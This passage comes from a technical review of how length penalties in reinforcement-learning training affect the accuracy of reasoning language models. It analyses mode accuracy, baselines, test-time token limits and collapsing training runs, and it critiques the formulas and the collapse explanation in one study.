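In this invented example, a short-output and a long-output version of a model each answer two problems 10 times.

| | Short outputs | Long outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 7 correct, 3 different wrong answers |
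| Problem 2 | 3 correct, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 with another | 4 correct; wrong answers given 3, 2 and 1 times |
| Accuracy of single outputs | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 45% |

Individual long outputs are less accurate than short ones because their answers vary more. But their wrong answers also differ from each other, so the correct answer is still the most common one on both problems. On the second problem, the short outputs give the same wrong answer.

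The trained models behaved similarly. As outputs grew longer, mode accuracy kept rising after the accuracy of single outputs leveled off or began to fall. On Qwen3-4B-Base, leakage rose steadily with length. In the other three main cases, it was lowest near the most accurate versions of the model and higher at shorter and longer lengths. Answers also varied among the shortest outputs, but there the model had not converged on any answer, and mode accuracy was low.

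Mode accuracy is also the accuracy of a majority vote, in which a user samples several outputs and keeps the most common answer. The best length is therefore greater for majority voting than for single answers, so a developer who serves single answers can use a stronger length penalty. On problem 2 in the example, extra votes make the short-output version's wrong answer more likely to win. The long-output version gives the correct answer a narrow lead, and if the shares in the table were its true probabilities, a vote among 64 new outputs would be right about 80% of the time. However, voting multiplies the compute needed for each problem and works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

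In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained seven Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters to write shorter outputs and sampled eight outputs per AIME 2025 problem. Average accuracy rose or stayed the same for all seven models. The number of problems solved at least once fell by one or two for three models and rose for two models. Training for brevity may have made some models' outputs less varied, but changes this small could be due to chance.

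### Correlations during training

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, tracked how length related to accuracy as the penalty took effect. They tested the Kimi k1.5 penalty and one that compares length with a fixed reference, each at coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2. They computed the correlation between length and correctness within each group of rollouts and averaged it over the training batch. For example, the correlation is −0.89 if a group's correct rollouts have 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and its wrong ones have 3,000 and 4,000, and +0.89 if the longer two are the correct ones instead.

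The average correlation between rollout length and correctness was negative at first, meaning shorter rollouts were more often right. It moved toward zero as training went on. A larger length penalty coefficient made both output length and training accuracy fall faster.

On three competition tests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), larger penalty coefficients also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. Accuracy evidently depends on how a model reaches a given length as well as on the length itself. When Arora and Zanette's 1.5-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy at their highest coefficient, 0.4, than at lower ones, they suspected that its outputs had shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

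Wang and colleagues call a negative expected correlation between length and accuracy overthinking and a positive one underthinking. Their measure compares only rollouts for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't distort it. In a set of 3,000 problems, *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. Long outputs therefore come mostly from hard problems, and they would be less accurate on average even if length had no effect.

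Even among outputs for the same question, shorter ones are more accurate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found this for most models it tested, and the effect was stronger on harder math questions. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 outputs per problem and also found that the longer ones were less accurate.

Shortening an output does not necessarily make it right. *Re²* examined individual cases and found that the long outputs had typically gone wrong early, by following a bad approach or overanalyzing the problem's assumptions, and that additional tokens rarely corrected them. In these cases the length resulted from the mistake, so a penalty that ends such an attempt sooner saves tokens but leaves the answer wrong.

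The token limit used in training can also produce a negative correlation between length and correctness. Wang and colleagues cut off rollouts at 8,192 tokens and count any that have not answered by then as wrong, so the longest rollouts in a group often fail only because they were cut off. As the model learns to finish in time, this effect disappears, and the average correlation would move toward zero even if the model had lost no useful reasoning. Fewer cut-offs should raise accuracy, however, so they do not explain why it fell.

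The sign of the correlation is a poor guide to when compression should stop, because training accuracy was already falling while the correlation was still negative and rising toward zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a batch average can hide the fact that the model writes too much on some problems and too little on others.

### Comparisons with unpenalized training

Reinforcement learning changes accuracy and length even without a length penalty. The results of Wang and colleagues, averaged over seven math benchmarks, show how much the measured effect of a penalty depends on the choice of baseline. Each cell gives accuracy and mean token count.

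| Model | Before training | GRPO, no length term | Kimi k1.5 penalty | Fixed-reference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4%; 8,809 | 69.5%; 5,689 | 60.3%; 2,993 | 66.3%; 4,712 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9%; 9,250 | 70.6%; 5,998 | 64.4%; 3,967 | 67.6%; 4,311 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 55.6%; 7,624 | 60.6%; 7,384 | 60.6%; 5,792 | 61.6%; 5,585 |

The Kimi penalty seems to raise the distilled model's accuracy by 5 points compared with the model before training. Training without a length term brings the same gain, so the penalty itself added no accuracy, but it shortened outputs by another 22%. On Qwen3-8B, the same penalty seems to shorten outputs by 57% and lower accuracy by 4.5 points compared with the model before training. Compared with training without a penalty, it shortens outputs by only 34% and lowers accuracy by 6.2 points.

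The models whose outputs were shortened more lost more accuracy. Relative to unpenalized training, the Kimi penalty cut outputs by 22%, 34% and 47% on the three models, and accuracy fell by 0, 6.2 and 9.1 points, respectively. This is suggestive at most, because there are only three models and they differ in other ways too.

The unpenalized runs also put some pressure on length. Qwen3-8B averaged 12,611 tokens on AIME 2024 before training, well above the limit of 8,192. The limit therefore acted as a mild length penalty, which may be why outputs shrank by 35% in a run without a length term. So the table compares strong length pressure with weaker pressure. Nohara and colleagues chose their higher limit so that fewer than 10% of rollouts would exceed it at the start.

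A mild length penalty can leave accuracy and output length almost unchanged. *To Think or Not to Think* trained three Qwen3 models with ALP and with plain GRPO and tested them on four math benchmarks. Average accuracy was 0.2 to 1.1 points higher with ALP than with GRPO. Outputs with ALP were 5% shorter for the 4-billion-parameter model, 1% shorter for the 8-billion one and 9% longer for the 1.7-billion one.

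Wu and colleagues compare their models trained to give shorter outputs only with the original models on AIME 2025. Their smallest model's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 24.6% while its outputs fell from 14,900 tokens to 8,900. The shorter length may have helped, for example by letting more outputs finish, but training on math problems could account for the whole gain.

### Where accuracy falls

A length penalty reduces accuracy more on some benchmarks than on others, and an average hides these differences. Wang and colleagues obtained the following results on each benchmark for Qwen3-4B, the model that lost the most accuracy.

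| Benchmark | No length term: accuracy | Tokens | Kimi k1.5 penalty: accuracy | Tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.1% | 915 | 93.3% | 437 | −2.7 |
| MATH-500 | 93.6% | 2,533 | 88.6% | 1,008 | −5.0 |
| AMC | 89.1% | 4,199 | 82.3% | 1,677 | −6.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 63.4% | 5,027 | 56.6% | 2,122 | −6.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 61.9% | 8,636 | 43.8% | 4,444 | −18.1 |
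| AIME 2025 | 50.5% | 9,087 | 37.3% | 5,867 | −13.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 31.7% | 9,427 | 20.5% | 5,394 | −11.2 |

Outputs shrank by 35% to 60% on every test, but accuracy fell most on the three competitions listed last. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the same penalty per token reduces accuracy more on harder problems. On AIME 2025, outputs shrank by the smallest percentage, but accuracy still fell by 13 points.

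*To Think or Not to Think* found that length matters mainly on questions that a model solves only some of the time, so the hardest problems are not necessarily the most sensitive to length. The paper sampled 64 outputs per question and counted a question as partly solvable if accuracy was above 25% and no higher than 75%.

Few questions on the easier benchmarks are partly solvable. Subtracting the paper's counts of easy and hard questions from the 500 in MATH-500 leaves 36 partly solvable ones for Qwen3-1.7B, 20 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 23 for the 8-billion-parameter model. If a penalty lowered accuracy on these questions by 20 points, the overall score would fall by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, which could be mistaken for noise.

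A length penalty can raise accuracy on some questions. *To Think or Not to Think* trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward of correctness minus the output's length as a share of the maximum. Outputs became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy fell slightly on the easiest questions and barely changed on the hardest, but it often rose on questions the model had solved 25% to 50% of the time. The paper's explanation is that long outputs on such questions add steps that lead the model away from a correct solution.

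The comparison was with the model before training, though, so the practice itself may have raised accuracy on questions the model was capable of solving. In a similar run with Qwen3-4B, mean length fell and then began to rise again, mostly because wrong answers grew longer. The paper suggests that the model may have been becoming less able to complete a valid solution.

In Arora and Zanette's experiments, a length penalty shortened outputs less on harder problems. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, their 7-billion-parameter model used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K than when trained without a penalty, but only 22% fewer on AIME 2024. Compared with the original model, its AIME outputs fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. On MATH-500, a coefficient of 0.1 cut outputs from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1 point.

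The small AIME loss is uncertain because, with 10 outputs per problem, the difference between two scores can have a standard error of up to 4.1 points. The true effect could be no loss or a loss of several points. Arora and Zanette also prove that a model that maximizes their reward still answers every problem correctly, but the proof assumes the model can put all its probability on a correct response to each problem. A real model has to work out the correct response in the text that the penalty shortens.

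Ling and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K alone, using either Arora and Zanette's penalty or their own bonus for short answers. They averaged results over three training runs for each setting. Each cell again shows accuracy and mean tokens.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6%; 1,629 | 92.4%; 4,141 | 54.7%; 12,816 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 89.2%; 226 | 90.7%; 2,329 | 48.7%; 9,721 |
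| Ling and colleagues' bonus, $\alpha=4$ | 90.1%; 218 | 91.3%; 1,906 | 55.7%; 9,056 |
| Ling and colleagues' bonus, $\alpha=10$ | 87.6%; 133 | 78.9%; 816 | 42.3%; 7,242 |

Training on grade-school problems also shortened the model's outputs on competition problems, which were not part of that training. With Arora and Zanette's penalty, AIME outputs shrank by 24% and accuracy fell by 6 points. That drop is less than two standard errors if each score's standard error is at its maximum, so it is likely real but not certain. The 7-point gap between the two penalties is about three standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

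The bonus protected AIME accuracy only at moderate strength. At $\alpha=10$ the model lost 12.4 points on AIME and 13.5 on MATH-500, more than it lost with Arora and Zanette's penalty in the table. The strength therefore matters at least as much as the formula. However, Ling and colleagues report that their method loses accuracy more gradually as outputs get shorter.

Their published results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model combine scores from two versions, which makes them look better than the results of any single version. The MATH-500 score, 85.1%, comes from the version with $\alpha=2$, while the GSM8K and AIME scores come from the version with $\alpha=5$. The $\alpha=5$ version scored 81.9% on MATH-500, a point below the original model. The $\alpha=2$ version beat the original on all three tests, but without an unpenalized run for comparison, its gains could come from ordinary training.

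Length penalties lower accuracy even on easy problems when a model's outputs are already short. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a penalty of 0.005 per token to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that used 78 tokens on a typical GSM8K problem. After 50 training steps, it used 29 tokens, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy also fell from 15.3% to 8.1% on a harder version of the test, and from 97.8% to 83.9% on a simple arithmetic test. The penalty removed steps that the model needed, because it had no long trace full of repeated checks to trim.

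Other reports of heavy compression also suggest that accuracy falls more on harder benchmarks. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on whole outputs shortened reasoning by more than 56% and lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 3.9 points. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a length reward shortened reasoning by 60% and lowered accuracy on the harder AIME benchmark by more than 25 points. The two papers used different models and rewards, so the comparison is rough.

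### Token limits in the test

The limit on output length during testing can change which penalty looks best. Wu and colleagues tested versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The Kimi k1.5 penalty did well at 2,000 tokens, where a model has to be brief to finish its answer. At 32,000, the same training had badly damaged accuracy. With another penalty, Laser, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell at first and later recovered, so its measured effect also depended on when training stopped.

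A limit on output length can make a length penalty appear to raise accuracy when it lowers it. Suppose a model would solve 70% of a set of hard problems without a limit, but 30% of its outputs hit the limit, and half of those would have ended in a correct answer. Its score is 55%. If the same model trained with a length penalty always finishes within the limit and solves 60%, it scores 5 points higher, although it would score 10 points lower without the limit.

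A result in *ExpThink* (2026) may partly reflect this. *ExpThink* divided MATH-500 into fifths by the length of the original model's outputs. On the fifth with the longest outputs, the shortened model used 73% fewer tokens and was substantially more accurate. The paper credits shorter and more direct solutions, but many of the original model's outputs in that fifth had hit the 16,384-token limit and failed. Finishing within the limit helps a user who has the same limit. Testing whether the reasoning also improved would require repeating the test with a higher limit, as Nohara and colleagues did.

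### Reaching the answer earlier or stopping sooner

A model can produce a shorter trace by finding the answer in fewer steps or by stopping sooner. Final accuracy and length do not distinguish the two. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separated them in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. They generated two traces for the same question under different instructions or settings, cut both at the same number of tokens, and made the model answer from what it had written. If the briefer setting gives more accurate answers only because its trace is already complete, the model has stopped sooner. If it also gives more accurate answers among pairs in which both traces are unfinished, the reasoning has progressed faster.

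They first compared the effort settings of gpt-oss, two open OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. On two sets of multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects, answers from finished low- or medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than answers from high-effort traces cut off at the same length. On open-ended math problems the gap was 33.5 to 42.0 points, but they sampled only one output per question.

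Most of this advantage came from stopping sooner. When Carlon and colleagues cut every trace at 512 tokens, the lower-effort traces led mainly because of pairs in which they had finished and the high-effort traces had not. When neither trace in a pair had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had enough tokens to finish.

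Prompt instructions gave mixed results. Telling Qwen3-14B to be concise and stay within a stated number of tokens shortened its traces by 12% to 17%, but accuracy at equal cut-off points hardly changed. Telling it to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer raised accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points on one question set. Accuracy also rose by 2.7 points where neither trace had finished, so part of the gain came from faster reasoning. At 2,048 tokens, the benefit was no longer clear.

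Carlon and colleagues did not test models trained with a length penalty. Such a penalty gives a correct answer that is 1,000 tokens shorter the same reward whether the model found a quicker method or skipped its final check. The model can skip a check on almost any problem, even when no quicker method exists. The check is usually redundant on easy problems, but it may catch an error on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

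The same test could compare a model before and after training with a length penalty. If training only made the model stop sooner, its unfinished traces would be no more accurate than the original model's traces cut at the same length. A developer could then save about as many tokens by stopping the original model early instead of retraining it.

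## Training runs in which length and accuracy collapse

Most of the penalized models described so far lost a few points of accuracy. A model trained with a length term for long enough can lose far more, and its outputs can shrink to a fraction of their former length. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, the most detailed study of such collapses, Lee and colleagues trained the same small model with 11 different rewards. Their measurements show clearly how a collapse unfolds, but their published formulas contradict their explanation of it.

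### Five runs on MATH-500

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 math problems, sampling 16 rollouts per problem. Only the reward differed between runs. Their main series used

$$r=c+0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)-\beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

plus a point for correct formatting. Here $\ell$ counts only the tokens in the reasoning trace, and $L$ is the training limit of 8,192 tokens. The second term is a bonus for short correct answers. The third applies to wrong answers, with weight $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to zero makes the length term correct-only, and Lee and colleagues ran that version with two random seeds.

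They count a run as collapsed if its traces average fewer than about 500 tokens on MATH-500 and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. Each cell below gives accuracy and mean total tokens. The starting model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Step | Correct-only, first seed | Correct-only, second seed | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
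| 200 | 86.2%; 5,142 | 87.8%; 4,753 | 89.2%; 4,666 | 88.0%; 4,793 | 88.2%; 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6%; 4,678 | 87.8%; 2,778 | 87.8%; 2,879 | 88.0%; 3,366 | 86.8%; 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%; 3,937 | 80.6%; 1,634 | 76.0%; 1,598 | 83.8%; 1,823 | 87.6%; 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%; 2,977 | 67.8%; 970 | 65.4%; 1,005 | 62.8%; 832 | 82.8%; 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%; 2,571 | 55.8%; 984 | 62.4%; 881 | 56.0%; 594 | 67.8%; 1,392 |
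| 1,200 | 84.4%; 2,255 | 59.6%; 591 | 65.8%; 901 | 61.8%; 991 | 66.2%; 1,453 |

At step 400, all five models were within about two points of the starting accuracy. The second correct-only run had halved its token count while losing one point of accuracy. Stopping there would have produced a useful model, but by step 800 its accuracy had fallen another 20 points.

Accuracy in the study closely follows output length, whatever the reward. Every published MATH-500 result above 2,400 tokens lies between 86% and 90%, and every result below 1,500 tokens lies between 55% and 68%. Between those lengths, most results fall from 84% to 76% as outputs get shorter. The runs seem to move down much the same curve at different speeds. A collapse may simply result from continued pressure to shorten outputs past the steep part of that curve.

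The first correct-only run, which Lee and colleagues call stable, also lost accuracy. Its MATH-500 accuracy dropped 3.4 points between the last two checkpoints, while its outputs were still shrinking. On OlympiadBench it fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, close to the 30.1% to 32.5% that three collapsed models scored. On AIME 2025 it solved three problems, down from nine. The run was therefore stable only on MATH-500, the easiest of the three tests and the one the study uses to define collapse.

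### Where the remaining tokens may be

Collapse is defined by the length of the reasoning trace, but the published tables give only total tokens. Lee and colleagues mark the earliest collapses at totals of 1,634 and 1,598 tokens. If the traces averaged under 500 tokens, the final answers must have averaged about 1,100 or more, which is long for a math answer. Either Lee and colleagues used a looser criterion, or the models had moved much of their working from the trace into the answer.

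The study also found that the share of groups with no variation in reward rose above one half in collapsing runs, which fits the second possibility. With a continuous length term, a group whose answers are all correct gets identical rewards only if all its traces have the same counted length. That could happen with 16 nearly empty traces, but almost never with 16 full-length solutions.

The reward encourages this behavior because, as described earlier, it penalizes tokens in the trace but not in the answer. If the model skips its trace and reasons briefly in the answer, that would also explain why accuracy levels off at around 60% instead of falling to zero. The evidence for this is indirect, though, and measuring trace and answer lengths separately would settle the question.

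### The sign of the term for wrong answers

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. They count collapses in all eight cases with a continuous penalty of this kind, and in one of six cases with other methods.

As printed, however, the formula favors longer wrong answers. With $\beta=0.10$, a wrong answer with a 1,000-token trace loses 0.088, while one with 7,000 tokens loses only 0.015. The analysis instead uses a wrong-answer reward of $-\beta\ell$, which falls as the trace gets longer. A single misprint is unlikely, because the same sign appears in the general formula, in a summary table, and in the appendix of exact formulas.

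That appendix covers nine of the 11 rewards. Two come from earlier methods, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut. GRPO-LEAD gives a correct answer $e^{-\ell/L}$ and a wrong answer a flat −1, so length doesn't affect the reward for a wrong answer. ReCut gives a correct answer one divided by its total length and a wrong answer the negative of that, so a longer wrong answer scores slightly higher. The next table sorts the runs by what the printed formulas do.

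| Effect of extra length on a wrong answer's reward | Rewards | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | Uniform penalty, $c-0.3\,\ell/L$ | 1 of 1 |
| None, but correct answers have a length term | Correct-only (two seeds), GRPO-LEAD, ACOER | 2 of 4 |
| Raises it | $\beta=0.01$, $0.05$ and $0.10$; ReCut | 4 of 4 |
| None, and no length term at all | Correctness only | 0 of 1 |

If the formulas are right, only one of the seven collapsed runs penalized long wrong answers. All seven rewarded brevity in correct answers. This reward is very strong in ReCut, where the difference in reward between correct answers of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens is twice the difference between a correct and a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens.

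It is also possible that the code used the opposite sign from the paper. If so, a larger $\beta$ should have caused a collapse at least as quickly as a smaller one. But accuracy at step 600 rose with $\beta$, from 76.0% at 0.01 to 83.8% at 0.05 and 87.6% at 0.10. That order fits the printed sign, under which a larger $\beta$ protects long attempts more, although three runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

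Whichever sign the code used, the length terms probably did cause the collapses, because the same model trained with a reward for correctness alone scored 88.8% at step 1,000 and used 4,091 tokens. The experiment does not show that the part applied to wrong answers was responsible.

### The argument from diverging advantages

Lee and colleagues propose that two effects cause the collapse. In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, a penalty on the wrong ones pushes the model weakly but constantly toward shorter answers. In groups where every answer is wrong, they argue, advantages grow without limit as the lengths become similar, and the resulting updates push the model hard toward zero length.

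The second part contains an algebraic mistake. For a group of two wrong answers, the proof gives an advantage of size $|\Delta\ell|/(2\sigma_\ell)$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. The mistake is in the next step, which has the advantage diverging as $\sigma_\ell$ goes to zero. The standard deviation of two numbers is half their difference, so the ratio is always 1. In a group of 16, the size of the advantage is limited to 3.87, as derived earlier.

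The coefficient still cancels in groups where all answers are right or all are wrong. In an all-wrong group, a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers therefore has as much influence as a weight of 0.10, which could explain why such a small weight matters at all. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets all 16 attempts wrong in 2.8% of groups, while one that solves it 90% of the time gets all 16 right in 19%. Since the starting model solved 88.8% of MATH-500, the all-correct groups probably supplied more of the pressure, and they supply it even when $\beta$ is zero.

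Lee and colleagues propose a second way that training with correct-only rewards could collapse, in which correct answers become so similar in length that their advantages grow without bound. The same limit rules out unbounded growth here, but because of the cancellation, the pressure to shorten does not fade as the lengths converge.

They also argue that penalties with a fixed threshold are safe because the reward has no slope on either side of the threshold. But GRPO compares the rewards of sampled rollouts and never uses that slope, so the penalty favors shorter rollouts whenever a group has rollouts on both sides of the threshold. A more plausible reason for stability is that this pressure ends once every rollout is below the threshold.

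### An adaptive reward

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER). Wrong answers get no length term. A correct answer earns

$$1+\alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-\ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6},$$

where the budget $B_t$ is 85% of a running average of correct trace lengths, and never below 512 tokens. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at each update while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% if accuracy has dropped by more than two points over the last 100 steps.

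On MATH-500, the trained model scored 88.4% with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction. Training for correctness alone cut outputs by 26%, so the length term accounts for a further 48% reduction from that level.

| MATH-500 level | Starting model: accuracy | Tokens | ACOER: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 2,814 | 97.7% | 603 |
| 2 | 95.6% | 3,266 | 96.7% | 845 |
| 3 | 91.4% | 4,374 | 92.4% | 1,580 |
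| 4 | 89.8% | 6,062 | 90.6% | 2,071 |
| 5 | 78.4% | 8,404 | 74.6% | 3,986 |

The loss on level 5 is five more errors among 134 problems, or about 4 points, with a standard error of about 5 points. It fits a penalty that does most harm to hard problems, but it could be due to chance. On MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 hard problems from the same collection, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%. OlympiadBench accuracy did not change, and the model solved two more AIME problems than before. These scores suggest that ACOER did little or no damage on hard problems in this run.

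It is less clear why the method worked. In a group where every answer is correct, GRPO cancels $\alpha_t$ just as it cancels a fixed coefficient, so lowering the weight reduces the pressure to shorten answers only in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. The weight can also exceed the fixed 0.3 used in the other correct-only runs. If it grows at every step, it can rise from 0.02 to its ceiling of 0.50 in about 160 steps.

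The formula is also incomplete as printed. While the budget is above its floor, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number for any correct trace more than 2% longer than the running average. The code must therefore cap the ratio. If it gives all traces over the budget the same reward, the reward no longer favors the shorter of two long correct answers, and this could matter more than the adaptive weight.

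The result also comes from only one training run. One of the two runs with the fixed correct-only reward passed the study's stability test too, so a single success is weak evidence that the adaptive version is safer.

### Collapses without a length penalty

Outputs can shrink during reinforcement learning even if length does not appear in the reward. Suppose that an update multiplies each rollout's probability by $1+\eta(r-\bar r)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\bar r$ is the expected reward. The average length then changes by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell)$. For the reward $c-\lambda\ell$, this is

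$$\eta\big[q(1-q)\,(\bar\ell_{\text{right}}-\bar\ell_{\text{wrong}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)\big],$$

where $q$ is the share of correct rollouts. The first term does not depend on the penalty. If half the rollouts are right and these are 1,000 tokens shorter on average than the wrong ones, it equals −250. With the uniform penalty in the study by Lee and colleagues and a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, the second term equals −146. Correctness would then be shortening the outputs more than the penalty does.

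*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with GRPO on a single geometry problem that it almost never solved. One rollout contained only the correct answer, a boxed 40, with no reasoning. The only correct rollout in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, so training strongly reinforced the bare guess. Average output on the test problems fell from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps, with most of the fall in the first 20. Accuracy also fell, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC.

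Of ten hard problems that the paper tried one at a time, three lowered MATH-500 accuracy, four raised it and three never produced a lasting reward. None of the 20 easier problems lowered it. The danger is that training rewards a guess, and a yes-or-no question is much easier to guess than a geometry problem.

In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models on yes-or-no judgments from Netflix, such as whether a user's query breaks sensitivity guidelines. The reward depended only on agreement with human labels. After about 70 steps, Qwen2.5-7B's outputs began to shrink rapidly. On the query task, they fell from about 300 tokens to 170, while the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. These scores are averages over five runs that differed by less than 0.01, so chance variation does not explain the drop.

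The effect depended on the model and the task. With the same training, Qwen2.5-7B got worse on three of the four tasks and better on the other, while Mistral-7B improved on all four. Dong and colleagues suggest that Qwen's mathematical style of reasoning is poorly suited to these judgments, so guessing becomes worthwhile sooner.

They also tried to restore the reasoning by changing the reward. A penalty for outputs under 1,000 tokens raised the length to about 990 tokens, but much of the added text was filler and the score rose only to 0.760. A length bonus given only to correct answers produced outputs of about 980 tokens and a score of 0.851. Since the two models scored differently with outputs of almost equal length, the drop in length alone does not explain the drop in accuracy.

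The algorithm and the training data can also make responses shrink. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model twice, changing only the loss function. Its responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. With harder math problems added to the training data, responses grew under GSPO too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced responses to nearly nothing on questions about audio.

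A study of length penalties therefore needs a run without one. Even that run may favor shorter responses if training caps their length, as *PAEC* (2026) also notes. The 8,192-token limit may explain part of the 26% reduction in Lee and colleagues' correctness-only run. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, plain GRPO also shortened outputs slowly, and a penalty on whole outputs sped this up.

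### Falling length as a warning

In the run on the single geometry problem, length collapsed before accuracy did, and the paper proposes output length as an early warning sign. The runs by Lee and colleagues partly support this. Between steps 200 and 400, outputs shrank by 1,237 to 1,975 tokens in the four runs that later collapsed, and by 464 in the one that did not. Accuracy was still normal in all five at step 400. The speed of shortening would therefore have given at least some warning, but one surviving run is too few to set a threshold.

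Length itself is a less reliable sign of collapse. ACOER reached 2,134 tokens and kept its accuracy, while the $\beta=0.10$ run had already lost six points of accuracy at 1,812 tokens. An alarm based on short outputs would also go off whenever a length penalty succeeded.

Output length does not always predict a collapse. In *Step-GRPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model trained with the Kimi k1.5 penalty and saw its validation accuracy fall from about 82% to 74% while its outputs got shorter. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a comparison model's reward began to collapse at about step 160 while its outputs grew longer.

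Lee and colleagues suggest watching the share of groups with identical rewards, which passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell but stayed below 35% in their stable runs. However, under a reward for correctness alone, the share also rises when a model learns to solve most of its training problems.

Another option is to test whether the reasoning still depends on the problem. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) calculate which prompt in a batch was most likely to have produced a given trace. If the model writes the same template for every problem, the correct prompt ranks first no more often than chance, which is 1.6% of the time in a batch of 64. A related score had a modest correlation of +0.39 with final performance on agent tasks, while measures of variety among outputs correlated slightly negatively with it. However, a trace can be specific to its problem and still be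 too short to solve it.

None of these signals replaces measuring accuracy on problems outside the training set. A rapid fall in length is a good reason to measure it more often than every 200 steps, the interval Lee and colleagues used, since one of their runs lost 21 points between consecutive checkpoints.

### Few seeds, one model size and low-rank training

One collapse shows that a correct-only penalty does not guarantee stability, but it is very little evidence of how often such penalties fail, because one collapse in two runs is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 99%. If the true rate were 50% regardless of $\beta$, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three runs with a positive $\beta$ would collapse.

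The batch settings may have made the outcome more dependent on the seed. They appear to allow eight rollouts per GPU in each update, so each update on a machine with eight GPUs would cover only four problems. A few unusual groups of rollouts early in training could then lead to different outcomes in two runs that differ only in their seed.

Lee and colleagues also trained with rank-16 low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The collapses show that even such a restricted change can destroy most of the benefit of long reasoning. Whether training all the weights would make a collapse more or less likely cannot be determined from these runs.

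Evidence from other studies is mixed. The collapsed runs ended with MATH-500 accuracy close to the 60.5% that Li, Lou and colleagues measured with a different model and a different correct-only penalty, so the outcome is not peculiar to one laboratory's setup. But Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B itself with the Kimi k1.5 penalty, which does penalize long wrong answers, and it did not collapse. The model scored 89.4% on MATH-500 with 2,718 tokens, compared with 92.4% and 5,140 tokens when trained without the penalty. Their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did not collapse either. However, they trained for only 100 steps, and the models of Lee and colleagues also showed no obvious problems after that many steps.

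Testing the central claim would not take much compute. A run takes about 48 GPU-hours, and the 11 configurations took about 528 in total. Ten runs with a penalty on long wrong answers and ten without would take about 960. If all ten runs with the penalty collapsed and five of those without it did, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

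## Experiments that change the penalty or the optimizer

If changing one part of training restores accuracy while everything else stays the same, that part contributed to the drop in accuracy. But many such changes also let outputs grow longer again, and accuracy may then recover only because the penalty has become weaker, so a fair comparison requires outputs of similar length.

Researchers disagree about whether the side effects come from the reward or from the optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into weight updates, and therefore about which to change.

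### A plain cut-off with a different optimizer

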